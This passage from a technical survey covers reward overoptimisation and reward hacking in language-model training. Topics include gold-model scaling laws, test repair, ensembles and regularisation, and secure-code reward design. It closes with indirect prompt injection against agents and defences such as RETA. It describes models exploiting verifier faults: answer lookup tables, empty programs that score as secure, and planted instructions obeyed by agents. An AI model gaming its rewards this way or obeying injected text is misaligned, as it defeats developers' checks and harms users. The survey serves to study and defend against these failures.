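Developers can repair the reward by adding a test that catches the bad work, but the new test may also reject correct work. Rajan had a language model write such tests, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Having another model check the repairs did not solve this. In one run, that model reported that 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A developer can avoid this by keeping a new test only if the correct fix passes it and the bad fix fails it. With that rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data.

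A test can accept the reference solution and still reject other correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a project that strengthened the tests of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 53 of those tasks, the new tests turned out to depend on details of the reference solution and had to be revised or removed. A developer therefore needs to check tests against several different correct solutions as well as bad ones.

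When a test checks for something that the task description doesn't mention, the developer can add the missing requirement to it. Zhang and colleagues did this in their SWE-Gym audit, without revealing the solution. They accepted a repair only if two models found no leaked answer and the task passed the whole audit again. Of 588 attempts, 184 succeeded.

One round of repairs is rarely enough. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes several rounds of automated and human checks on a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. One round flagged 387 tasks for revision, and the next still flagged 200. By the end, the developers had repaired or removed 480. Rajan then tried to get wrong solutions accepted on 100 of the remaining tasks and succeeded on 23. One of those solutions stored the answers to the tested queries in a table. Training can expose further faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes to training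 environments during a run that had begun with an audit.

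## Deciding how far to optimise

Even a well-tested verifier has faults that its developer has not found, and longer optimisation makes an agent more likely to exploit them. The developer therefore has to choose an optimisation budget large enough to achieve the available improvements but small enough to avoid overoptimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the budget is the number of attempts. For training, it may be a number of steps or a limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy.

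### An experiment with a gold reward model

To find the best budget, a developer needs to measure true quality at every stage, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They treated its scores as the measure of true quality and used it to label pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

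The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 attempts by proxy score was "A sponge", the correct answer. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34, compared with 0.48. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold model is an imperfect judge, so the experiment doesn't capture any further gap between its scores and what people want.

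### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and found that these formulas fitted the later scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient b describes how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain, and both a and b differ between the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

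The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

and the gain there is b times this value.

To convert the best-of-n peak into a number of attempts, a developer needs the KL divergence that selection causes. Rank all the model's possible outputs by score, and let v be the share of outputs that score below a given one. That output wins if the other n − 1 attempts all score lower, which has probability $v^{n-1}$. Selection therefore makes it $n v^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected outputs. Since log v averages −1/n for selected outputs, the result is

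$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula is exact only if scores never tie and every output has a very small probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats it as an upper bound in general. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero for any n.

With a = 1 and b = 0.3, the peak is at d = 1.67, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.78, or about 43 attempts.

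| Attempts | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Four attempts are enough to achieve 73% of the largest possible gain. Under these formulas, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. At half the best value of d, best-of-n keeps 75% of the peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps 85%. At twice the best value, best-of-n keeps none of it and reinforcement learning keeps 61%.

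A developer could estimate the best-of-n peak from a small pilot, because the gain divided by d is a − bd, which is linear in d. In the example, gains of 0.607 at n = 4 and 0.764 at n = 10 are enough to recover both coefficients. But the estimate is sensitive to noise. If the second gain were measured 0.03 too low, the predicted peak would move from 43 attempts to about 21. This would do little harm here, because the true gain at 21 attempts is 0.82.

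### What changes the peak

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, because b fell steadily with size. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

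A KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. Otherwise, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers caution that these results may depend on their training settings.

KL limits also do not transfer between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement, so a limit that suits best-of-n could stop reinforcement learning much too soon.

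Collecting new comparisons during training should allow a larger budget. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The experiment did not test either assumption.

### Training directly on preferences

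Some methods use human comparisons to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score for an answer with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The coefficient β plays the same role as in the KL penalty.

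Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Runs with loose KL limits peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well.

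The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that policy size mattered little. A likely explanation is that the policy also serves as the reward model in these methods, so a larger policy means a larger reward model.

The decline can happen because the comparisons leave most answers unconstrained. Suppose a model can give answers A, B or C, and starts out equally likely to give A or B. Two raters compare A with B and disagree about which is better. The loss is lowest whenever A and B stay equally likely, even if the model almost always gives C, which nobody has rated. The loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship, among models of the same size, between how accurately a model predicted the preferences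 and how good its summaries were.

### How the budget depends on the data

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

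$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from the policy being able to move only so far. The second comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the policy has no information about the quality of any others. Even a perfect choice among n normally distributed values improves on the average by at most about σ√(2 log n).

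The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 0.1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the budget from 4.8 to 11.0 and the largest possible gain by about half. But a developer would not know p for a real task, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one. It also predicts that the gain levels off rather than falls when K is too large.

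The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 attempts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, one proportional to log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The data clearly support sharply diminishing returns, but they don't always support the exact formula. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts, and some of the benefit of more data may have come from a greater variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy yet.

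### Early stopping

A developer can save the policy at regular intervals and keep the version that does best on a held-out measure, instead of predicting the peak. In a run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics reached its highest gold score, 31.2% on a separate benchmark, at around step 240. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

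The problems that early stopping can catch depend on what the developer holds out. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used rewards from a formal verifier, a program that checks proofs that code meets its specification. The final model's training reward was 0.752, but its reward on held-out tasks had fallen to 0.539. The same verifier scored both sets of tasks. Comparing the two scores can reveal that a model has fitted its training tasks too closely, but if the model has learned to exploit a fault in the verifier, its held-out score will rise too. Detecting such an exploit requires a different and better measure.

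Choosing the version with the highest score also favours versions that scored well by chance. If 20 saved versions are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. The developer should measure the chosen version again on new tasks before reporting the improvement.

The held-out score may also not follow the usual curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues on methods that select among outputs. They found that true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Stopping at the first drop would work badly if quality later recovers. If quality falls from the start, the developer needs a better reward, because no amount of optimisation against the current one will help.

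### Reward-model ensembles

A policy can exploit a single reward model's mistakes, but several models may not all make the same ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

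Suppose five models score one answer 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0, and all five score another answer 0.8. The first answer has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.8, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher by lowest score, 0.8 to 0.4, and by average minus half the variance, 0.8 to about 0.5.

In an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues', the two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 attempts. The plain average did overoptimise when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to do this, and it noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well.

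An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on real human preferences and still found overoptimisation. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

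Ensembles did better when their members differed more. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose members were only fine-tuned separately with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Pretraining is the much longer first stage of training, on general text. In the best-of-n test on summaries, the selected output beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with separate fine-tuning and 90% with separate pretraining. Coste and colleagues' members differed only in fine-tuning, so their better results are probably due partly to the artificial labels. A design that needs less computation puts several scoring heads on one shared network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads reached gold scores similar to those of a full ensemble. However, members that share a network seem especially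 likely to share errors.

Adding members therefore has a limit. If each member's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

for k members. With a correlation of 0.5, five members remove 40% of the error variance, and even an unlimited number would remove only 50%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for the trained policy. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that would be best for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

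### Regularisation for correlated proxies

A different kind of penalty can guarantee an improvement without correcting the reward. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that the starting policy visits. They measure how far the new policy moves from the starting one with the chi-squared divergence (χ²) between their visit counts. This is the average ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the starting policy's, taken over the states and actions the new policy visits, minus 1.

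Let g be the proxy's gain in units of its standard deviation under the starting policy. The true reward's gain, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The derivation splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it under the starting policy. Changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

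Suppose r is 0.8. If the proxy has gained 0.45 and χ² is 0.25, the true reward has gained at least (0.45 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.19. If training continues until the proxy has gained 1.1 and χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8, or about −0.13, so the true reward is no longer certain to have improved.

The chi-squared penalty penalises behaviour that was very rare before optimisation much more heavily than a KL penalty does. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the harmful policy had a KL divergence of only about 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 900,000.

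Measuring visit counts instead of individual actions matters for agents that take many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two measures are equivalent.

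The researchers compared the penalties by true reward, where higher is better:

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

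The new penalty made a large difference for glucose, but the difference for the chatbot was within the variation between runs. These results also use the best penalty strength in each case, which a developer could identify only with a good measure of the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues have to estimate the visit counts with a second network, and the guarantee depends on knowing the correlation. The penalty also helps little when the agent needs to find a solution that the starting policy almost never produces.

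### From learned rewards to tests

These curves come mostly from learned rewards, and a test suite that returns only pass or fail behaves differently. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task pass, and 80% of those are correct. With more attempts, best-of-n is more likely to find one that passes, so the chance that the selected attempt is correct approaches 80%. That chance never falls as attempts are added, provided that passing attempts are more likely to be correct than failing ones. The KL divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.2), or about 1.6, however many attempts the model makes, whereas the usual formula would give 5.9 for 1,000 attempts.

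*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) compared two ways of selecting very short programs, by running them and by scoring them with a simple learned verifier. The true score was the share of eight input–output pairs that a program reproduced. When programs were selected by running them, the true score rose from 0.08 with one attempt to 0.83 with 2,048. With the learned verifier, it peaked near 512 attempts and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, though in a larger set of possible programs it levelled off instead of falling. But the true score was itself defined by running the programs, so selecting that way could not fail in the way that a real test suite can.

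Reinforcement learning can also do more harm than selection, because a policy can learn a habit that passes the tests on many tasks. Faulty verifiers made accuracy collapse in one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments but did almost no harm in Zhang's. None of these experiments fitted Gao and colleagues' formulas to training with tests as the reward, so a developer has no good basis for using the formulas to predict when such a run will peak.

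A held-out measure is still needed when a program supplies the reward, as it did in Arunkumar and colleagues' access-control experiment. The sufficiency verifier's score gave no sign of padding, but the number of features the model named rose above the level in every other run within the first third of training. A developer tracking that number could have stopped training long before the end.

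## Rewarding security and usefulness together

An agent that writes software should produce programs that work and that attackers cannot misuse. Suppose it adds a page to an expenses app where employees can open their receipts. One version checks that a receipt belongs to the person requesting it, and another shows any receipt to anyone. If the tests only involve employees opening their own receipts, both versions pass. *DualGauge* (2025) points out that secure and vulnerable programs usually behave identically on normal inputs. A security check therefore has to search for an input that causes harm. If it finds none, either the program is secure or the search was too weak.

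### What a clean result means

The easiest check to run is a static analyser, a program that looks for known dangerous patterns in source code without running it. According to *SPLASH* (2026), analysers are good at flagging dangerous code that is present, but a missing security check often leaves no pattern to match. The page that shows every receipt may not contain any suspicious lines. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a test on code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

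*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared analysers' warnings with independent security tests. On one set of 140 Python tasks, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model that wrote them. Two common analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. On a set of web-server tasks, attacks succeeded against 39% of one model's flagged programs and 41% of all its working programs, so a warning did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. People also find security hard to judge. Two experienced engineers labelled the same 50 programs as secure or insecure and agreed on only 33.

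A check that reports only flaws will also pass a program that does nothing. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the example of a program that returns a constant or leaves out the requested operation, so it never reaches the step where the vulnerability would be. Deleting code can therefore raise a security score, much as padding raised the sufficiency verifier's score in the access-control experiment.

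*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested PromSec, a method that keeps revising a program until an analyser reports no issues. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs secure, but 60% of the programs did not work, and only 13.3% passed unit tests for both function and security.

Lunghi and colleagues found a similar problem in web-server tasks. The servers had to accept outside connections, but an analyser rule warned against this. When they passed the warning to a model while it was writing the code, the model often followed it and made the server unreachable. For one model, the share of servers that were successfully attacked fell from 32% to 22%, partly because the attacks could no longer connect. The share that worked fell from 66% to 48%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 39% to 29%.

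### Adding, multiplying and gating

A developer who wants programs to be both secure and useful has to combine two scores into one reward. In the table below, the function score is the share of functional tests that a program passes, and the security score is 1 if the security check finds no flaw and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Function | Security | Average | Product | Reward only if both are perfect |
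|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly works, vulnerable | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Half works, secure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mostly works, secure | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Works fully, secure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the empty program scores 0.05 higher than the vulnerable one. Even this small difference matters under GRPO. In a group of two empty and two vulnerable attempts, the empty ones get an advantage of +1 and the vulnerable ones get −1.

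Changing the weights does not reliably solve this, because a weight that works on easy tasks can reward an empty program on hard ones. If security has weight w, the empty program scores w and the vulnerable one scores 0.9(1 − w), so the empty program scores higher when w is above about 0.47. On a harder task, where a vulnerable attempt passes only 10% of the functional tests, the empty program scores higher when w is above about 0.09.

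Multiplying the scores removes the reward for an empty program, but also the reward for functional progress in a vulnerable one. If every attempt in a group is either empty or vulnerable, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A gate, which rewards a program only if it meets a set condition, can be even stricter. Suppose 20% of attempts pass every functional test and a quarter of those are secure. With eight attempts per task, all eight rewards are zero about 17% of the time if the gate requires only that the program pass the tests, and about 66% of the time if the program must also be secure.

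Multiplying the function score by the analysers' verdict also makes false alarms more harmful. Lunghi and colleagues' analysers flagged 90% of one model's working programs on a third set of tasks, RiskyPy, and a model judge rated about half of the flagged programs safe. With a multiplied score, 47% of the working programs would have received no reward despite being judged safe. This is an extreme case, because the benchmark's designers chose tasks on which analysers raise warnings.

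For evaluation, it makes more sense to require that a program pass both the functional and the security tests, because one that fails either is unfit to deploy. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) warns that an average can hide a catastrophic failure in either property. It recommends counting outputs that satisfy both and reporting the two scores separately, since different weaknesses can produce the same joint score. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* uses the strict requirement as its main measure, but adds a softer one that weights security by how many functional tests pass. A developer could train on a softer score and hold out the strict one for evaluation.

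### Clean programs that did not work

In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) tried to address sparse rewards by giving partial credit. Their reward was 0.6 times a function score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit, a Python analyser. A program earned a function score of 0.2 if it was valid Python, 0.4 if it also ran without an error, and 0.6 if it printed anything. The remaining 0.4 depended on the share of tests it passed.

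This design helps a model that forgets to print its answers, but a program that only prints a zero earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, even if it passes no tests. That is more than the 0.6 earned by a program that passes every test but gets the lowest security score.

The pilot compared four versions of a small model on 20 programming problems each. Bandit flagged no security problems in any of the programs, but three versions passed no tests, and the fourth passed at least one test on only one problem. In one version, only 15% of the programs were valid Python. The average reward was between 0.40 and 0.41, of which the security term contributed 0.40.

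(The reported averages do not seem to include the partial credit. In the version that had no reinforcement learning, 45% of the programs were valid Python, which should have brought its average to at least 0.45.)

A security score that is the same for every attempt raises the total but cannot guide training. In the pilot, the version without reinforcement learning also failed every test, so the results do not show that the models learned to write useless code to stay clean. Most of the problems required a short calculation, which leaves few opportunities for a security flaw. In an earlier comparison of three larger models, the model that solved the fewest problems (1.3%) wrote the cleanest code (99.7%), and the one that solved the most (14.3%) wrote the least clean code (96.3%).

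### Protecting against empty "safe" code

SecCoderX, a training method that Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, introduced, has explicit safeguards against empty programs. The method trains on 24,000 programming requests designed to invite security flaws. Writing tests for all of them would have been too expensive, so the reward compares each new program with the one the original model wrote for the same request:

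$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\, r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 for correct formatting, and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if a learned reward model classifies the program as secure and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The last term, $r_{\text{ast}}$, measures how similar the two programs' structures are on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring variable names.

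| Program (correctly formatted) | Reward |
|---|---|
| Secure, same length and structure as the original | 8 |
| Vulnerable, same length as the original | 2 |
| Vulnerable, 70% longer | −1 |
| Empty | −3 |
| Secure, 70% longer, structural similarity 0.5 | −5 |

An empty program has a positive security score and a negative length score, so multiplying them gives a negative reward, and a higher security score would lower it further. The product also penalises some good repairs. If a ten-line function needs seven lines of extra checks, the secure version scores lower than an equally long vulnerable one, and lower than an empty program. Wu and colleagues let a program grow by more than it can shrink because most security fixes add code, but a percentage limit leaves little room in a short function.

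The comparison with the original is also useful only if the original was worth preserving. If the original gave wrong answers, a secure program with the same errors can still earn close to 8.

Wu and colleagues evaluated the method by effective safety rate, which is the average function score across all programs, with unsafe programs scored as 0. Across two benchmarks, the rate rose from 32.5% to 35.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Two earlier methods for training models to write secure code lowered it to about 20%, mostly because the programs worked less well. However, one of the benchmarks detects flaws by analysing the source code. On CWEval, which runs the programs, the rate rose by 3.9 and 1.4 percentage points for two of the three models and fell by 0.9 for the third.

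Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time. Removing the length term lowered safety by 5.7 points and slightly raised functionality, which is surprising because the term was meant to protect functionality. They suggest that the term helps by keeping the search close to the original program. Removing the structural term lowered functionality by 5.6 points but raised safety, and the effective safety rate was slightly higher than with the full reward.

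### Attacking the program during training

A developer can also run the program under attack and score what happens. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, built FALCON, a system that does this. A language model writes short scripts, called probes, that run the new code with hostile inputs. The probes do not contain the correct result. FALCON runs them in an isolated environment and records what the program does, including its outputs, errors and side effects. A separate verifier decides whether the record shows a security violation.

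Probes can be faulty too. A probe might replace the function it should test, or perform the forbidden operation itself and then report a violation. FALCON rejects such probes and counts a violation only if the record links it to the code under test. In one set of experiments, these checks rejected 11% of the probes.

The verifier first looks for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules to detect violations, and can pass unresolved cases to a model judge. The judge sees the record of a run but not the source code, so it has to assess only that run instead of every run the code might allow. On labelled examples, GPT-5.2 judged 88% of cases correctly from the records, compared with 61% from source code. The crash check and the rules alone were correct 97.5% of the time. These figures measure how well the verifier judges a given attack, but not how often the probes find an existing flaw.

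Le and colleagues used GRPO to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 655 tasks, with three runs for each of six rewards. Half of every reward was the share of unit tests passed. The other half came from FALCON, from a static analyser called REAL, from a learned scorer called SecCodePRM, or from the average of two of these. They evaluated the models on 164 other tasks by the share of programs that passed both functional and security tests. None of the rewards used those tests.

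| Source of the security score | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned scorer and static analyser | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON with one of the other two | 57.3% and 52.0% | 70.9% and 77.3% |

All six training rewards rose, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought every run was succeeding. But when the smaller model was trained with rewards from the analyser or the learned scorer, its held-out score eventually fell while the reward kept rising.

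Pairing the two weaker scorers did not help, probably because both judge source code without running it and so share many errors. Adding FALCON to either one gave much better results. These pairs also did better than FALCON alone, likely because the other scorers penalise some flaws that the probes never trigger.

The training reward still gave empty programs credit. To avoid punishing correct code, Le and colleagues left out the model judge during training and gave a security score of 0 only when the crash check or a fixed rule found a violation. All other programs got a security score of 1, even when no probe produced usable evidence, so an empty program could earn a total reward of 0.5. A program that passed every test and resisted the probes earned 1, so useful code still earned more whenever the model could produce it.

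The probes were also fixed throughout training. A model wrote them once, after reading the original policy's solutions. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could learn to resist these probes and remain vulnerable to others. The held-out tests also ran the programs, so they resembled FALCON's method more closely than the other two scorers' methods. This may account for some of FALCON's advantage, although a security measure that runs the program is also closer to what a developer cares about.

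### Repairing code against a security score

The gap between reported and real progress can also appear without training. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini write programs for CWEval's 119 security-sensitive tasks and revise them in up to five rounds, using one of four kinds of feedback. Hidden tests measured the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

| Feedback | Reported gain in security (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
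|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| Static analyser | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Model judge reading the code | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack tests with expected results written by a model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

The model judge's score rose by 16 points, while the held-out measure did not improve. In the last row, a model had to invent both the attack and the correct response to it, so a program that behaved properly could still fail. FALCON raised the held-out score from 61.3% to 86.6%, but its reported gain was also larger than the gain on the hidden tests.

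Lunghi and colleagues found the same pattern when analysers guided models on RiskyPy. In all 12 comparisons, guidance significantly increased the share of programs that worked and produced no warnings. But according to an independent model judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two, both with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models. Asking this model to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser worked nearly as well.

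Gains were also smaller on realistic projects. On 186 tasks that required changes to existing software, FALCON raised the share of GPT-5.4's solutions that passed the security tests from 20.3% to 25.3%. About 71% passed the functional tests. The other three models gained between 3 and 5 points in security.

### Agents that read untrusted data

Agents also need to be secure. An agent that books travel or answers email reads text written by strangers, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The user's request is legitimate, so the agent should complete it and ignore the planted instructions.

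*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task, and benign utility is the same measure for runs without an attack.

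An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. He and colleagues therefore argue that blocking an attack counts as a solution only if the agent also does what the user asked. In their tests, a filter called PromptGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks on a small model from 33.3% to 10.3%, but utility under attack also fell, from 44.5% to 25.5%.

Reporting both rates still doesn't show how often an agent is useful and secure in the same run, because it can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 successful attacks on its own defended model and found that the model had also completed the user's task in 75 of them. Across all 1,838 attacked runs, utility was 74.5%, but the agent completed the user's task without obeying the attacker in only about 70.4%. The second figure is the closest equivalent to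 counting programs that are both working and secure.

RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. It uses separate rewards for not completing the attacker's task, for completing the user's task and for the quality of the agent's reasoning. The algorithm normalises each reward within a group of attempts before adding them, so when every attempt resists the attack, the security reward no longer affects the update. But because the rewards are added rather than multiplied, an agent that does nothing still gets the full security reward. In some of the remaining failures, the agent treated information it needed as unsafe and gave up on the user's task. Adding the rewards may have contributed to this, though the researchers did not test multiplying them.

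### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. A fixed test uses the same planted texts against every defence. An adaptive attacker observes how the defended agent responds and revises the text until something works. He and colleagues tested both kinds on a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Defence | Success rate, fixed attacks | Utility, fixed attacks | Success rate, adaptive attacks | Utility, adaptive attacks |
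|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 65.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign, an earlier training method | 3.5% | 58.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 59.2% | 2.9% | 55.8% |

The fixed results cover 420 cases, while the adaptive results cover 40 cases chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable. It is therefore best to compare defences within a column. Against fixed attacks, the filter looks about as secure as the two training methods. Against adaptive attacks, it is no better than no defence.

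RETA has the lowest attack success rates, but it is not clearly the best defence under adaptive attack. Meta-SecAlign completed the user's task in 69.2% of runs and obeyed the attacker in 12.5%, so it completed the task and resisted the attacker in at least 56.7% of runs. RETA did both in at most 55.8%. The difference is small for 240 runs per defence. Which defence is preferable depends on how much worse it is to obey an attacker than to leave a task unfinished.

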